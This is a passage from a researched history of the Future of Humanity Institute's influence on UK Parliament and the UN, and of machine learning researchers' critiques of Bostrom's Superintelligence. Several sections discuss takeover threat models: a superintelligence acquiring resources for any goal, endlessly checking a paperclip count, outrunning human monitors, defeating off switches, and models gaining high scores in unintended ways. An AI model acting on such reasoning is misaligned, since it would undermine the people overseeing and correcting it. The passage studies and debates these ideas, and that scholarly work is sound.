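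Under the heading of changed policy, Oxford wrote that Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" the Commons committee's recommendation of a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It dated the testimony to 24 March 2016, two months too early. According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the inquiry had opened only two days before that date. Oxford also dated both committees' reports to 2017, but one came out in October 2016 and the other in April 2018. These errors look careless, but they don't show whether the testimony informed the recommendation.

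At the hearing, Warman told Cotton-Barratt that the government was about to set up a council on the ethics of data science, and asked whether AI needed one too. Cotton-Barratt did not think so yet. He said that data science already involved the same kind of algorithms as current AI, so a council for data science might be about right for now, and the question could wait a few years. Five months later the committee nonetheless recommended a separate commission on AI, to work closely with the data council that the government was already setting up.

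FHI's written evidence fits the claim much better. FHI and its three partner organisations had proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, named after Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. The Oxford Martin School (2016) described the institute's proposal as a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry representatives and ministries. Cotton-Barratt had given much the same list in a separate written submission, which the committee quoted. The committee's own commission was clearly similar, and was to include philosophers, social scientists, lawyers, engineers, people from industry and members of the public.

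However, the committee noted that another organisation, Future Advocacy, had also asked for a Warnock-style inquiry, and that the innovation charity Nesta had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016. Jennings had praised the Warnock model on the first panel in May, before Cotton-Barratt spoke. The committee also left out FHI's proposal for regulatory bodies in government and industry, and concluded that it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector. "Informed" is therefore a fair word for the institute's written evidence, which was one of several sources for an idea already in circulation, but not for its testimony.

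FHI was not firmly committed to the model. In the Lords a year later, Ridley asked Bostrom whether Britain could repeat what the Warnock report had done for reproductive technology, by settling the ethics first and then inviting researchers in. Bostrom answered "Not exactly", and doubted that anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. He preferred that Britain try to "occupy the moral high ground", so that talented people who wanted to work for responsible employers would choose to work there.

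Cotton-Barratt's spoken evidence is reflected more clearly elsewhere. He had told the MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in research on AI's long-term effects, giving FHI and its Cambridge counterpart as examples, and that it had the "intellectual leadership". In its conclusions the committee called the country "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI" and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". The MPs seem to have accepted FHI's assessment of its own field, though Oxford did not claim this influence in its case study.

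Almost ten years later, in the Lords' *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Tarassenko (2026) supported a colleague's proposal for a commission on the ethics of general superintelligence and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute could help to run it. The Commons committee had wanted to base its own commission there in 2016. Three weeks before the debate, Lord Fairfax had told the House of Lords (2026) that superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity". Lord Tarassenko named four experts for the commission to consult: Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. All four are known for AI research or run companies that build AI.

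### Did Bostrom's testimony lead to more money for PhDs?

Oxford's claim about the Lords is weaker. In the case study, the university wrote that the committee had recommended more funding for PhD places in AI and machine learning "following testimony from Bostrom" and written evidence from FHI. The order of events is correct, but the wording misleadingly suggests that Bostrom persuaded the committee to make the recommendation, when he did not ask for PhD places.

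Wooldridge argued for more PhDs three times. He told the peers that an Oxford student finishing a doctorate in machine learning could reasonably expect to be a millionaire within a few years, because so few people had the skills. He said that Britain needed "more PhDs with the right kinds of skills", and he repeated the point when the chairman asked for closing recommendations. Hall, whose review for the government was about to appear, agreed that the country should pursue PhDs and master's degrees aggressively. Bostrom cited the example of Canada and warned that academics who could earn half a million dollars a year in industry would need a good reason to stay in universities. His evidence supports spending more on university AI in general, rather than on doctoral places in particular.

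Oxford also linked Bostrom and FHI to a recommendation that funders insist that applicants show awareness of how others might misuse their research. Bostrom said nothing about grant applications at the October hearing. Lord Swinfen asked about researchers' awareness of misuse seven weeks later, in a session on cybersecurity with witnesses from Imperial College and the Alan Turing Institute. FHI's written evidence could have played a part, since the institute had held a workshop on malicious uses of AI that year and was turning the findings into a report. This link is therefore more plausible than the one about PhDs, but any influence would have come from the institute's specialists on misuse rather than Bostrom's testimony.

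Oxford's best-documented claim about Parliament concerns the least powerful body, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. In October 2017 the group quoted Allan Dafoe, the head of FHI's governance team, as saying that AI was both a national and an international issue. It then recommended looking at the subject through "both a national and international lens". The recommendation closely matches Dafoe's statement, but hardly anyone would have disagreed with either. None of the recommendations in the case study is a change of policy in itself, because committees and groups can only advise ministers.

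### The Lords' verdict, and who came back in 2020

The Lords committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses before it published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. The peers used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems, which perform specific tasks, unless they said otherwise. They thought these systems were likely to have the greatest effect on people's lives. They wrote that there had been "little to no progress" on general AI, citing only Wooldridge's written evidence.

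On the one question where FHI had something unusual to tell them, the peers relied on Wooldridge, the computer scientist, and treated the more mundane risks as the real ones. They are unlikely to have felt they were overruling Bostrom, who had sat next to Wooldridge and not contested the point. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* called it short-sighted to dismiss human-level AI, and pointed readers to Bostrom's work and to surveys in which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years. Cotton-Barratt had given MPs similar figures in 2016, but Bostrom gave the Lords none in person. The technology law body SCL reported that a later Lords inquiry, into large language models, was blunter and called fears for human existence exaggerated.

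On 14 October 2020 the Lords held a hearing to follow up on the 2018 report. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists Hall and Wooldridge as witnesses again, but the third witness this time was Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist who studies automation and work. Lord Clement-Jones repeated his opening question from 2017, with a horizon of five years instead of ten. Wooldridge had reread his evidence and stood by his earlier predictions. He recalled that he and Hall had both asked for more trained people, and he was pleased that the government had since set up new centres for doctoral training. The witnesses worried about privacy, lost jobs and people trusting brittle software too readily, but nobody brought up general AI.

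Bostrom's absence does not mean the Lords had turned against FHI. Hall now sat on the government's AI Council and Wooldridge directed the AI programme at the Alan Turing Institute, so both could report on what ministers had done. Susskind could answer the questions about employment that the pandemic had made urgent. Around the same time, the Lords committee on risk planning was taking written evidence from Ord for an inquiry into FHI's main interest.

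## The United Nations and other international bodies

Bostrom spoke at UN headquarters in New York on 7 October 2015, at one of the many side events that countries and agencies hold while the General Assembly is in session. Sandberg writes in FHI's final report that the UN invited Bostrom to address its 70th General Assembly, which could suggest a speech to the Assembly itself. FHI's members had real access to international bodies, but AI was often a minor subject on those occasions.

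### Bostrom's side event in New York

Georgia's mission to the UN organised the meeting with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). Its main subject was national plans for dealing with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Georgia had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's support, and it wanted to help others do the same. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended, and a briefing on AI was one part of the programme. Bostrom gave the briefing with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. According to Tegmark's *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015), his own talk starts almost two hours into the recording, and Bostrom's starts 20 minutes later.

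UNICRI included AI because it thought that terrorists with dangerous materials might use autonomous machines to deliver them, and because it had a new programme on the security implications of AI and robotics. Gizmodo reported that Bostrom instead told delegates that superintelligence was an existential risk and that the problem of controlling it was still unsolved. He said the solutions that occur to people first tend to fail on closer examination.

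Bostrom asked for a field of research on controlling AI that would attract leading mathematicians and computer scientists. He also wanted close cooperation between safety researchers and AI developers, and a commitment from everyone involved to develop AI for the common good. He was asking the diplomats to back this work, but they could do very little of it themselves because it depended mostly on people who were not present.

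The grand description of Bostrom's briefing came later. In 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute wrote only that Bostrom had spoken alongside Tegmark at UN headquarters, and gave the event's full title. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) used the phrase "special side event". UNICRI (2016) may have added to the confusion by listing the briefing under the heading "At the General Assembly" in slides about its new centre for AI and robotics. Ough's statement that Bostrom briefed a UN committee is also slightly inaccurate, since this was a one-off meeting with no power to decide anything.

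Oxford left the meeting out of the impact case study it submitted for the 2021 assessment. It instead cited Bostrom's 2017 talks to the G30, a private group of senior bankers and economists, and to the World Intelligence Congress in China, along with a 2016 seminar for Bank of England staff. It claimed that such work had contributed to these institutions' emerging policies on ethical AI. But the evidence it listed was web pages and media coverage of the talks, which can't show that anyone changed a policy.

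### A report for Finland's foreign ministry

Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs paid for *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), a report by the Global Priorities Project, which was a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Owen Cotton-Barratt was one of the report's six authors. They launched it at the Finnish Embassy in London, according to an Oxford announcement on the website carbondioxide-removal.eu (2017).

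In February 2016, twenty academics, diplomats and policy experts from five countries met in Oxford for two days to suggest what governments might do. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that they came up with more than 140 objectives. They ranked three highest: a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, international planning for engineered pandemics, and a series of side events at conferences such as Davos. The last of these would have meant more events like Bostrom's appearance in New York.

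The six authors then made their own selection from 107 proposals. They removed duplicates, vague ideas and anything that mattered mainly to one research community. Each of them scored the rest separately, in random order, for difficulty, value and the resources already going into it. They cut the list to 17, then six, and finally recommended three:

- rules for research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight;
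- international plans and exercises for a severe engineered pandemic;
- more attention to existential risk among governments and international organisations.

None of the three proposals is specifically about AI. The Global Priorities Project listed superintelligence as a possible existential risk, but gave AI only four paragraphs in a survey of seven kinds of risk. The rule against proposals aimed at a single research community probably explains much of this, because many ideas for making AI safe were for AI researchers to carry out. A proposal for far more research money reached the last six but was dropped after feedback from a workshop.

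Under the third recommendation they discussed a General Assembly resolution, a UN commissioner for future generations and a UN office for existential risk. They warned that a weak office might persuade everyone else that the future was no longer their problem, and that governments might adopt every suggestion without any tangible result. They also cautioned against campaigns "which risk alienating the research and technology communities", whose help would be essential. So by 2017 people at FHI had seen that attention from governments could lose them support among researchers, though the warning isn't evidence that it did.

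### Dafoe at the European Parliament

The European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence held a public hearing on AI and security on 10 October 2018. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (2018) lists four speakers on two panels. Allan Dafoe spoke on the second panel, about regulating AI in defence. The other three speakers came from security policy think tanks, and none of the four represented a laboratory or company that builds AI.

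The Parliament had called for an international ban on autonomous weapons the month before, with 566 members in favour. Wendy Anderson, a former Pentagon official, said she did not think bans worked, citing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Dafoe was more interested in what Europe could do about an arms race. *AI: The security disruptor* (Singh, 2018) reports Dafoe's view that the EU could act as a counterweight to the United States and China because its members were already trying to build rules that balanced innovation with social values. Dafoe also called the governance of advanced AI the most important issue of this century.

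That last claim is close to Bostrom's, but Dafoe's background in international relations made him an obvious person to ask about an arms race. His team, the Center for the Governance of AI, also spoke to researchers, and it listed its European Parliament appearance in the same sentence as talks at NIPS (now NeurIPS).

### Ord and the wording of *Our Common Agenda*

Toby Ord's work with the UN lasted longer than Bostrom's and is easier to compare with what the UN later published. It began publicly with a signed piece, *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020), for the UN Development Programme's annual *Human Development Report*. The theme that year was the Anthropocene, the idea that human activity has become a dominant influence on the planet. WAER (2020), an American radio station, quoted the programme's head, Achim Steiner, as writing that "the dominant risk to our survival is ourselves".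 Ord and Nick Beckstead had told the British chief scientist much the same in 2014, but environmental scientists had also been saying it for years, so Steiner may not have got it from Ord.

Ord contributed again to a later edition, *Uncertain Times, Unsettled Lives*, this time on the institutions that might manage existential risk. One commentary, *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, called the piece intriguing but argued that managing these risks requires communities as well as big institutions.

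Ord was one of many advisers to the office of UN Secretary-General António Guterres on existential risk and future generations. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a policy paper on the same subject, thanks Ord for his time, along with Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor at Georgetown, and Sophie Howe, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. It also thanks the team in Guterres's office working on his plan for reforming the UN.

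Guterres published that plan, the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), in September. By the account of sympathetic commentators at the time, Ord had pressed two points: that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. Both points are in the text. Guterres dealt with young people and future generations under separate headings, and wrote that the world must be ready for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". (He gave 10.9 billion as the number of people still to be born this century. A chart in the same document shows that this is the projected world population in 2100.)

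For future generations, he proposed a special envoy, a declaration of duties towards them, a "Futures Lab" to assess the long-term effects of policies, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that had been inactive since the last trust territory became independent. For major risks, he proposed a report to governments every five years and an Emergency Platform that would automatically bring leaders together in a large enough crisis of any kind.

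Ord probably had more influence on the UN's language about existential risk than on its proposals for future generations. The UN had already taken up future generations before his work. A UN commission complained in 1987 that living people were using up the options of later ones, UNESCO adopted a declaration on future generations in 1997, and Guterres credited the idea of an envoy to his predecessor's 2013 proposal. Existential risk was a newer category at the UN. The Global Priorities Project noted in a 2017 report that the UN's main framework on disasters didn't discuss it. Guterres's wording also closely matches that report. He wrote that with the nuclear age "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction", and the 2017 report describes humanity gaining "the practical capacity to bring about its own extinction". The idea has been common since the 1950s, so the match is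 at most weak evidence of influence.

The term "existential risk" also became looser. Guterres called large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity, which hardly fits the definition Bostrom had given delegates in 2015. Guterres also hoped that a new digital agreement would promote regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". That phrase comes at the end of a list about internet access, personal data and misleading content, which suggests that he didn't mean the technical problem of AI alignment, despite the similar wording. His examples of the next extreme event include a pandemic, a war, a cyberattack and, lastly, scientific or technological developments "gone awry", the only example that could cover AI.

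### Boris Johnson borrows a line

Twelve days after Guterres published his plan, Boris Johnson spoke to the General Assembly about climate change. He compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old who roughly knows how to drive and can unlock the drinks cabinet, and quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that people are just old enough to get into serious trouble. Britain was about to host the COP26 conference in Glasgow, and Johnson wanted other countries to give up coal, switch to electric cars, pay for climate projects in poorer countries and plant trees.

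Ord's priorities differed from Johnson's. In *The Precipice* he had put the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Johnson's quotation is good evidence that Ord's name and phrasing had reached Downing Street, but almost no evidence of whether Johnson accepted Ord's view of AI, because he used a general remark about human immaturity to support a policy he already had.

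### What governments kept in 2024

Guterres's proposals needed the agreement of governments. Ord kept working on one of them, a declaration on future generations. In January 2023, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), with Ord as one of its four authors, set out what the declaration might contain. Guterres made his own case two months later in the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023).

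In September 2024 governments adopted the Pact for the Future, which refers in its opening to "rising catastrophic and existential risks", and attached a Declaration on Future Generations to it. Both of Ord's subjects therefore appeared in the agreed texts. But governments only took note of the proposal for a special envoy and did not create the post. They also did not set up the Emergency Platform, and they left the Trusteeship Council dormant.

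The Club of Rome, best known for its 1972 warning about the limits to economic growth, thought the Pact failed future generations. Its *With climate change now at our doors* blames competing nation states rather than Guterres, who could not act freely. British ministers, too, accepted FHI's language more readily than its proposals for new posts, but the obstacle was greater at the UN because nearly 200 governments had to agree.

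### Why a philosopher was useful there

The UN divides responsibility for disasters among agencies for health, food, weapons and the environment. "Existential risk" gave officials a single term for the worst cases in all of these areas. Guterres wanted this kind of general approach, with preparations that were "agnostic" about which crisis came next. A specialist in a single hazard would have found it harder to offer such an approach.

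The moral argument also appealed to UN officials, probably because it supports stronger international cooperation. The Global Priorities Project explained that a country that reduces an existential risk pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the worldwide benefit. Most of the people who benefit are not yet alive, so they cannot vote or contribute. Each government therefore has a reason to do too little and leave the rest to others.

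Finally, Ord represented no government and had no product to sell, which matters in an organisation where members suspect each other's experts. He was not neutral about existential risk, though. He wanted people to take it seriously, and so did FHI's largest funder. These reasons are inferences from what UN officials wrote about risk, not from anything they said about choosing Ord. The reasons also apply much better to general questions about the future than to technical questions about AI.

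### Who advises on AI now

The UN has since created bodies specifically for AI. In a digital agreement attached to the Pact, governments promised an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel has 40 seats for experts, who serve as individuals. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that senior government and industry officials spoke at meetings of the Security Council and the General Assembly in September. The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the evidence backed by some 30 countries.

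FHI closed before the UN panel existed, and Ord's and Bostrom's earlier work with the UN did not entitle either of them to a seat. The panel's job is to assess scientific evidence about what AI can do and how it affects people, which favours candidates who study the systems directly. A philosopher could still qualify as an individual expert.

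## How machine learning researchers judge an outsider, and what they wrote about Bostrom

Machine learning researchers tend to trust a result once other people can use it. Someone with a better training method usually posts a paper and the code, other groups try the method on their own problems, and it spreads if it works for them. The main conferences add prestige, but they are slow, and researchers often don't wait for them. After the Chinese company DeepSeek posted a paper on its R1 model in 2025, other teams built on it for months before *Nature* published a refereed version. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

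An outsider can therefore earn standing without a computer science degree or even peer review by producing something that insiders can run, measure or build on, but *Superintelligence* contained nothing they could use in these ways.

### Blogs, forums and a separate audience

FHI had little interest in ordinary academic rewards. According to Sandberg, its members tried to show that a neglected topic mattered, invent the concepts needed to study it, and hand it on to others once it had matured. They also took their conclusions directly to the politicians, entrepreneurs or research fields they thought needed them. In 2006 the institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. Many people who work on AI safety still publish on LessWrong first.

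A forum gives its users detailed replies within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in this field. But forum posts mostly reach the forum's other regulars. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were busy, and that nobody wanted to write them. Krueger also warned LessWrong's users that some established researchers saw them as overconfident beginners because the forum had endorsed claims without much support.

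Until quite recently, Krueger says, most academics thought of the AI safety community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Both are describing AI safety as a whole, of which FHI was one part, and although they are well placed to judge, a survey would be better evidence. But Transformer had little reason to exaggerate the distrust, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was FHI's largest donor under an earlier name. Saphra adds that safety is now a very popular subject among computer science students.

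In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, the UCLA researcher Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the AI safety community's "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They examined prize competitions, among other practices, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Ahmed had worked on the project. Ahmed and her colleagues argued that the community kept its influence because its members were spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

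In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled meeting these people at academic and industry events as a graduate student at Berkeley. She described them as a tight cluster that was not necessarily mainstream. Some computer science professors later took money from the community's funders to buy time off teaching, and thought of it as just another grant. A researcher could therefore join the work without being persuaded by Bostrom or anyone else. However, Ahmed and her colleagues began their study in 2022, so it can't show how researchers received *Superintelligence* eight years earlier.

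Outsiders other than FHI's philosophers also had trouble with computer science reviewers. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which Ahmed's article appeared, told Hendrix that several of their contributors had struggled to publish work on the power of AI companies. Reviewers had found it too negative or too sweeping. Many of those contributors strongly opposed FHI's ideas, and Burrell and Metcalf described the rejected papers as empirical. Computer science reviewers seem to have been wary of broad claims about AI and society from either side, with or without data.

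### Ernest Davis on intelligence and power

AI researchers who responded to *Superintelligence* in print mostly disputed its arguments. They thought that Bostrom misunderstood intelligence, that nobody could check such distant predictions, or that it was too early to worry. They only occasionally objected that he lacked technical experience. Several of those who wrote at length worked in areas of AI other than machine learning, such as language processing or systems engineering. These responses show how well-informed critics saw the argument, but they are much weaker evidence of the views of the typical NeurIPS author, who probably never wrote about the book.

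Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book within months of its publication. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised the book's opening chapters on the possible routes to superhuman intelligence as "the best survey of this material that I have seen", but he thought most of the rest was seriously flawed.

Davis objected that Bostrom had treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit, and had even written differential equations for it. Engineers can measure a machine's speed and memory, but nobody knows how these relate to intelligence. Davis wrote that if one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. He also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Humans came to dominate the planet with brains somewhat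 bigger than those of our ancestors, but the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice, and Davis asked what would happen if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that shares Bostrom's worries, published a reply. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* pointed out that Bostrom had called the equations illustrative and had accepted that physics limits intelligence. It also argued that saving time was the danger, because a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do more than a century of thinking in an hour. The machine might still have to wait for slow physical work, such as building a particle accelerator, which would give people a better chance to monitor it.

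MIRI has the stronger argument about speed, because a rival who can think for a century before anyone answers has an enormous advantage, even if the thinking is ordinary. Wilks (2019), a specialist in language processing, took Davis's side in a lecture at Gresham College in London. He said that a machine's intelligence might come from a huge memory with very good retrieval, and that engineers can always get more raw speed by running processors in parallel. His point about what makes a program clever is fair, but it does not make a fast and clever program less powerful.

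Davis's criticism is stronger on how quickly machines could improve themselves. MIRI's reply conceded that a great deal depends on whether each improvement in a machine's programming ability makes the next one easier, or whether progress keeps stalling. In 2014 nobody could test this. AI systems now help to write the software for their successors, so researchers can start to measure the effect, which weakens the complaint that this part of the argument is untestable.

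### Would a machine that understood morality follow it?

Bostrom had written that programmers would have to define moral terms all the way down to basic machine operations. Davis's most original objection was that ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that could manipulate people, as Bostrom feared, would need to know what they considered moral, and Davis could not see why it would then be hard to make the machine behave accordingly.

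Davis suggested that the designers choose a group of admirable people who were already dead, so that the machine could not change their minds, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He did not want the machine to search for a deeper morality of its own. He wrote that he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the moral standards of 1700 than with one that worked out morality for itself.

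MIRI answered that a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them, and that a machine could understand morality in the same detached way. People can also tell more easily whether a program is getting better at vision than at ethics, because they disagree about the right answers to ethical questions.

Each side was partly right. Language models learn from ordinary text what most people would disapprove of, without anyone having to define "wrong" in code, so Davis's forecast about understanding was much better than Bostrom's. But developers still cannot guarantee that a model will act on what it has learned, which was MIRI's point.

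Davis also thought an off switch would be simple, such as a device hidden inside a robot that would cut its power on a signal, or set off a small grenade. That might work for a single robot, but software can run on many computers at once. DeepMind's later work with FHI's Stuart Armstrong on interrupting AI systems suggests that at least one leading developer found the problem worth studying.

Davis was not complacent about AI in general. He did not object to rules that would stop research far short of human intelligence, though he did not expect them to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future. He never suggested that a philosopher should not have written the book. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI, for comments on the review, so he had shown it to someone likely to disagree with it.

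### Uncertainty, goals and the author's experience

A machine learning researcher who reviewed the book thought Bostrom had largely ignored the limits of prediction, which are familiar from everyday work with data. When people forecast the weather or a share price, small errors grow, and beyond a certain point more computing power hardly helps. Even a very intelligent machine would therefore often be unsure what its actions would lead to.

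The disagreement is clearest in Bostrom's example of a machine ordered to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to check. The reviewer replied that an intelligent agent would hold back when it was unsure what further effort would achieve. But this reply depends on the reviewer's definition of intelligence, which includes saving energy. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a highly capable machine that places no value on saving energy or any other resource, and such a machine would have no reason to stop checking.

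The reviewer also compared how fast people and computers think with how fast they can communicate. By a rough estimate, the brain carries out 10^15 operations a second while a person conveys about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10^13. For a computer that does 10^10 operations and sends 10^9 bits a second, the ratio is only 10. People can share so little of what they think that they have to guess what others are thinking, and much of their social intelligence may have developed for that reason. A machine without this limit might never match that intelligence, and so might never beat people at everything. The argument is interesting but does little to weaken Bostrom's case, because he required superiority in nearly every domain, not all of them, and a machine could be dangerous with much less.

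The reviewer's point about goals has held up better. Machine learning systems have objective functions, the scores that training is meant to improve, but in 2014 these mostly suited narrow tasks such as labelling pictures. The reviewer thought they had little in common with the single "final goal" that Bostrom gave his imaginary machines, and noted that even the simplest person balances several conflicting aims. Today's language models go through several kinds of training, and nobody writes a final goal into them. The paperclip machine is therefore a poor description of how developers build AI, although a model can still learn to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend.

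The reviewer also complained that Bostrom said almost nothing about data, which was driving the field's recent success and could already help companies predict people's behaviour. The later growth of models trained on enormous amounts of text and images supports this criticism. Governments could limit companies' use of data without settling any question about superintelligence.

To illustrate the difficulty of prediction, the reviewer cited Jules Verne, who correctly imagined in 1865 that Americans would be the first to reach the moon but had them fired there from a giant gun. Detailed preparations based on Verne's novel would have been useless. Bostrom's defenders could answer that he was asking for research on control, not detailed rules, but the warning applies to the research too, since work on a machine with one fixed goal may not help much with other kinds of machine.

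This reviewer did bring up Bostrom's background, suspecting that some of his mistakes came from never having put a learning system to practical use. The reviewer thought that people outside research tend to imagine it as a planned journey that governments can speed up or stop, when it is more like exploring without a map. The reviewer also thought that anyone proposing regulation needed to work closely with researchers, but welcomed philosophers to the debate. FHI responded by inviting the reviewer to give a seminar.

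An argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but Bostrom's argument has premises about what engineers are likely to build, and a reader who cannot check those premises has good reason to ask what he knows about engineering. Ministers are usually in that position. Machine learning researchers are better able to judge the premises, so they have less need to rely on credentials once they have read the book. Credentials probably matter more before that, when a busy researcher is deciding whether a long book by a philosopher is worth the time. The reviewer had read the book, and used Bostrom's inexperience to explain what the rest of the review had already argued were errors.

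### Joanna Bryson's two corrections

Bryson's complaint about Bostrom was sharper and concerned something he had told politicians. She had spoken just before him at the Westminster meeting chaired by Lord Rees on 19 July 2018. The APPG for Future Generations gives the year as 2017, but CSER reports that the meeting was on a Thursday, which matches 2018 and not 2017. CSER also links to Bryson's write-up of her remarks.

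Bryson had told the parliamentarians that finding the right action requires a search, which soon becomes enormous. With 100 possible actions, there are 10,000 plans of two steps and 10 billion plans of five steps. By her account, Bostrom then said that DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo showed both exponential progress and how AI could overcome this difficulty. Bryson replied on her page that progress at Go had been linear, and that people could have predicted to within a few months when a machine would overtake the best human players. She added that people had designed Go to be fun for humans, so the same techniques might not work on problems nobody had designed.

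Her evidence against one of Bostrom's examples included graphs from Miles Brundage, whose *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) had reviewed *Superintelligence* favourably in the journal *Futures*. But steady progress can still end in machines that surpass people, as it did at Go, and AI has since become very good at programming and mathematics, which nobody designed as games. Bryson also predicted that nobody would combine all these abilities in one system and give it the motives of an ape. General-purpose models have made the first half of that prediction out of date. The second half is still reasonable, but Bostrom's argument never required a machine with an animal's motives.

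Her other correction was about who deserved credit for work on AI safety. She wrote that Bostrom had told the meeting that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years and a few groups in places such as Oxford and Berkeley were working on it. "This is false and drives me insane," she commented. Engineers had worked for decades on software whose failure could hurt people, and she regarded AI safety as part of that work. She had defended a doctorate on engineering human-like AI systems in 2001 and had a paper in a symposium on safe learning agents a year later.

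*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a paper by two philosophers, discusses a definition that would settle the matter in Bryson's favour. Under it, a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They point out that this conflicts with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Bostrom presumably meant the narrower problem of controlling machines more capable than people, which did have few specialists. The two summaries of the meeting do not settle exactly what he said, since both report him calling the control problem a well-established academic field. But if Bryson remembered correctly, her listeners could have left believing that hardly anyone had tried to make AI safe before FHI took an interest.

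Researchers in any field would resent that, and they would also resent the person who said it. Bryson still worked with Bostrom's colleagues. She co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI with Brundage and FHI's Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans.

### Yann LeCun and the charge that it was too early

Yann LeCun, who became chief AI scientist at Meta, was the most eminent machine learning researcher to dismiss the danger. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In an early comment, he said that if there were any risk of an "AI apocalypse", it would not arrive for another few decades. Muehlhauser replied that he and Bostrom had been saying the same thing all along. They roughly agreed with LeCun about the date, but disagreed with him about whether to wait before working on the problem.

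In 2023 LeCun gave a different reason, telling the BBC that AI would not take over the world and that the idea was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends. Bostrom argued that machines would acquire resources because resources are useful for almost any goal, so LeCun's objection does not answer him, though it is a good answer to films in which robots want power for its own sake. A stronger version of the objection would be that developers need not build machines that pursue goals so relentlessly, and people at FHI disagreed about that.

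In an interview with TIME, LeCun compared fears about people misusing AI, for example to design lethal pathogens, to stories about James Bond villains, and said that some people were "in the business of being paranoid". That remark criticized the people raising the fears, though not Bostrom specifically. According to TechSpot, he also told *The Wall Street Journal* that language models were less intelligent than a house cat and that their fluency misled people. Such models now do many kinds of expert work, so the comparison is no longer much of a guide to their abilities. LeCun's narrower claim, that making language models more advanced will not produce general AI, does not depend on that comparison.

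Hinton and Bengio came to the opposite conclusion. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and when an interviewer asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, he answered, "That's not inconceivable." The three prizewinners disagreed even though each had as much technical experience as anyone. Inexperience may explain some of Bostrom's particular mistakes, but it cannot explain why someone would believe his main conclusion. Michael Wooldridge's judgement that general AI was "not in sight", which influenced the Lords so much in 2018, was also one expert opinion among several.

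### Researchers who were already interested

Some leading figures in AI, including Demis Hassabis and Stuart Russell, had spoken at FHI's conferences before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. FHI gave an early manuscript to people attending its 2011 conference. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years among believers in these ideas and is now one of their harshest critics, told Hendrix that Hassabis and Shane Legg had co-founded DeepMind because they expected superintelligence to be the pivotal event in human history. Torres's account carries some weight because Torres has no wish to flatter DeepMind or Bostrom. It suggests that Hassabis and Legg did not need the book to convince them.

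Conn (2015) writes in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, and that this "changed quickly" over the year as Bostrom's book became more popular and researchers met at a conference in Puerto Rico. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that had organised the conference, so she probably wanted to report success.

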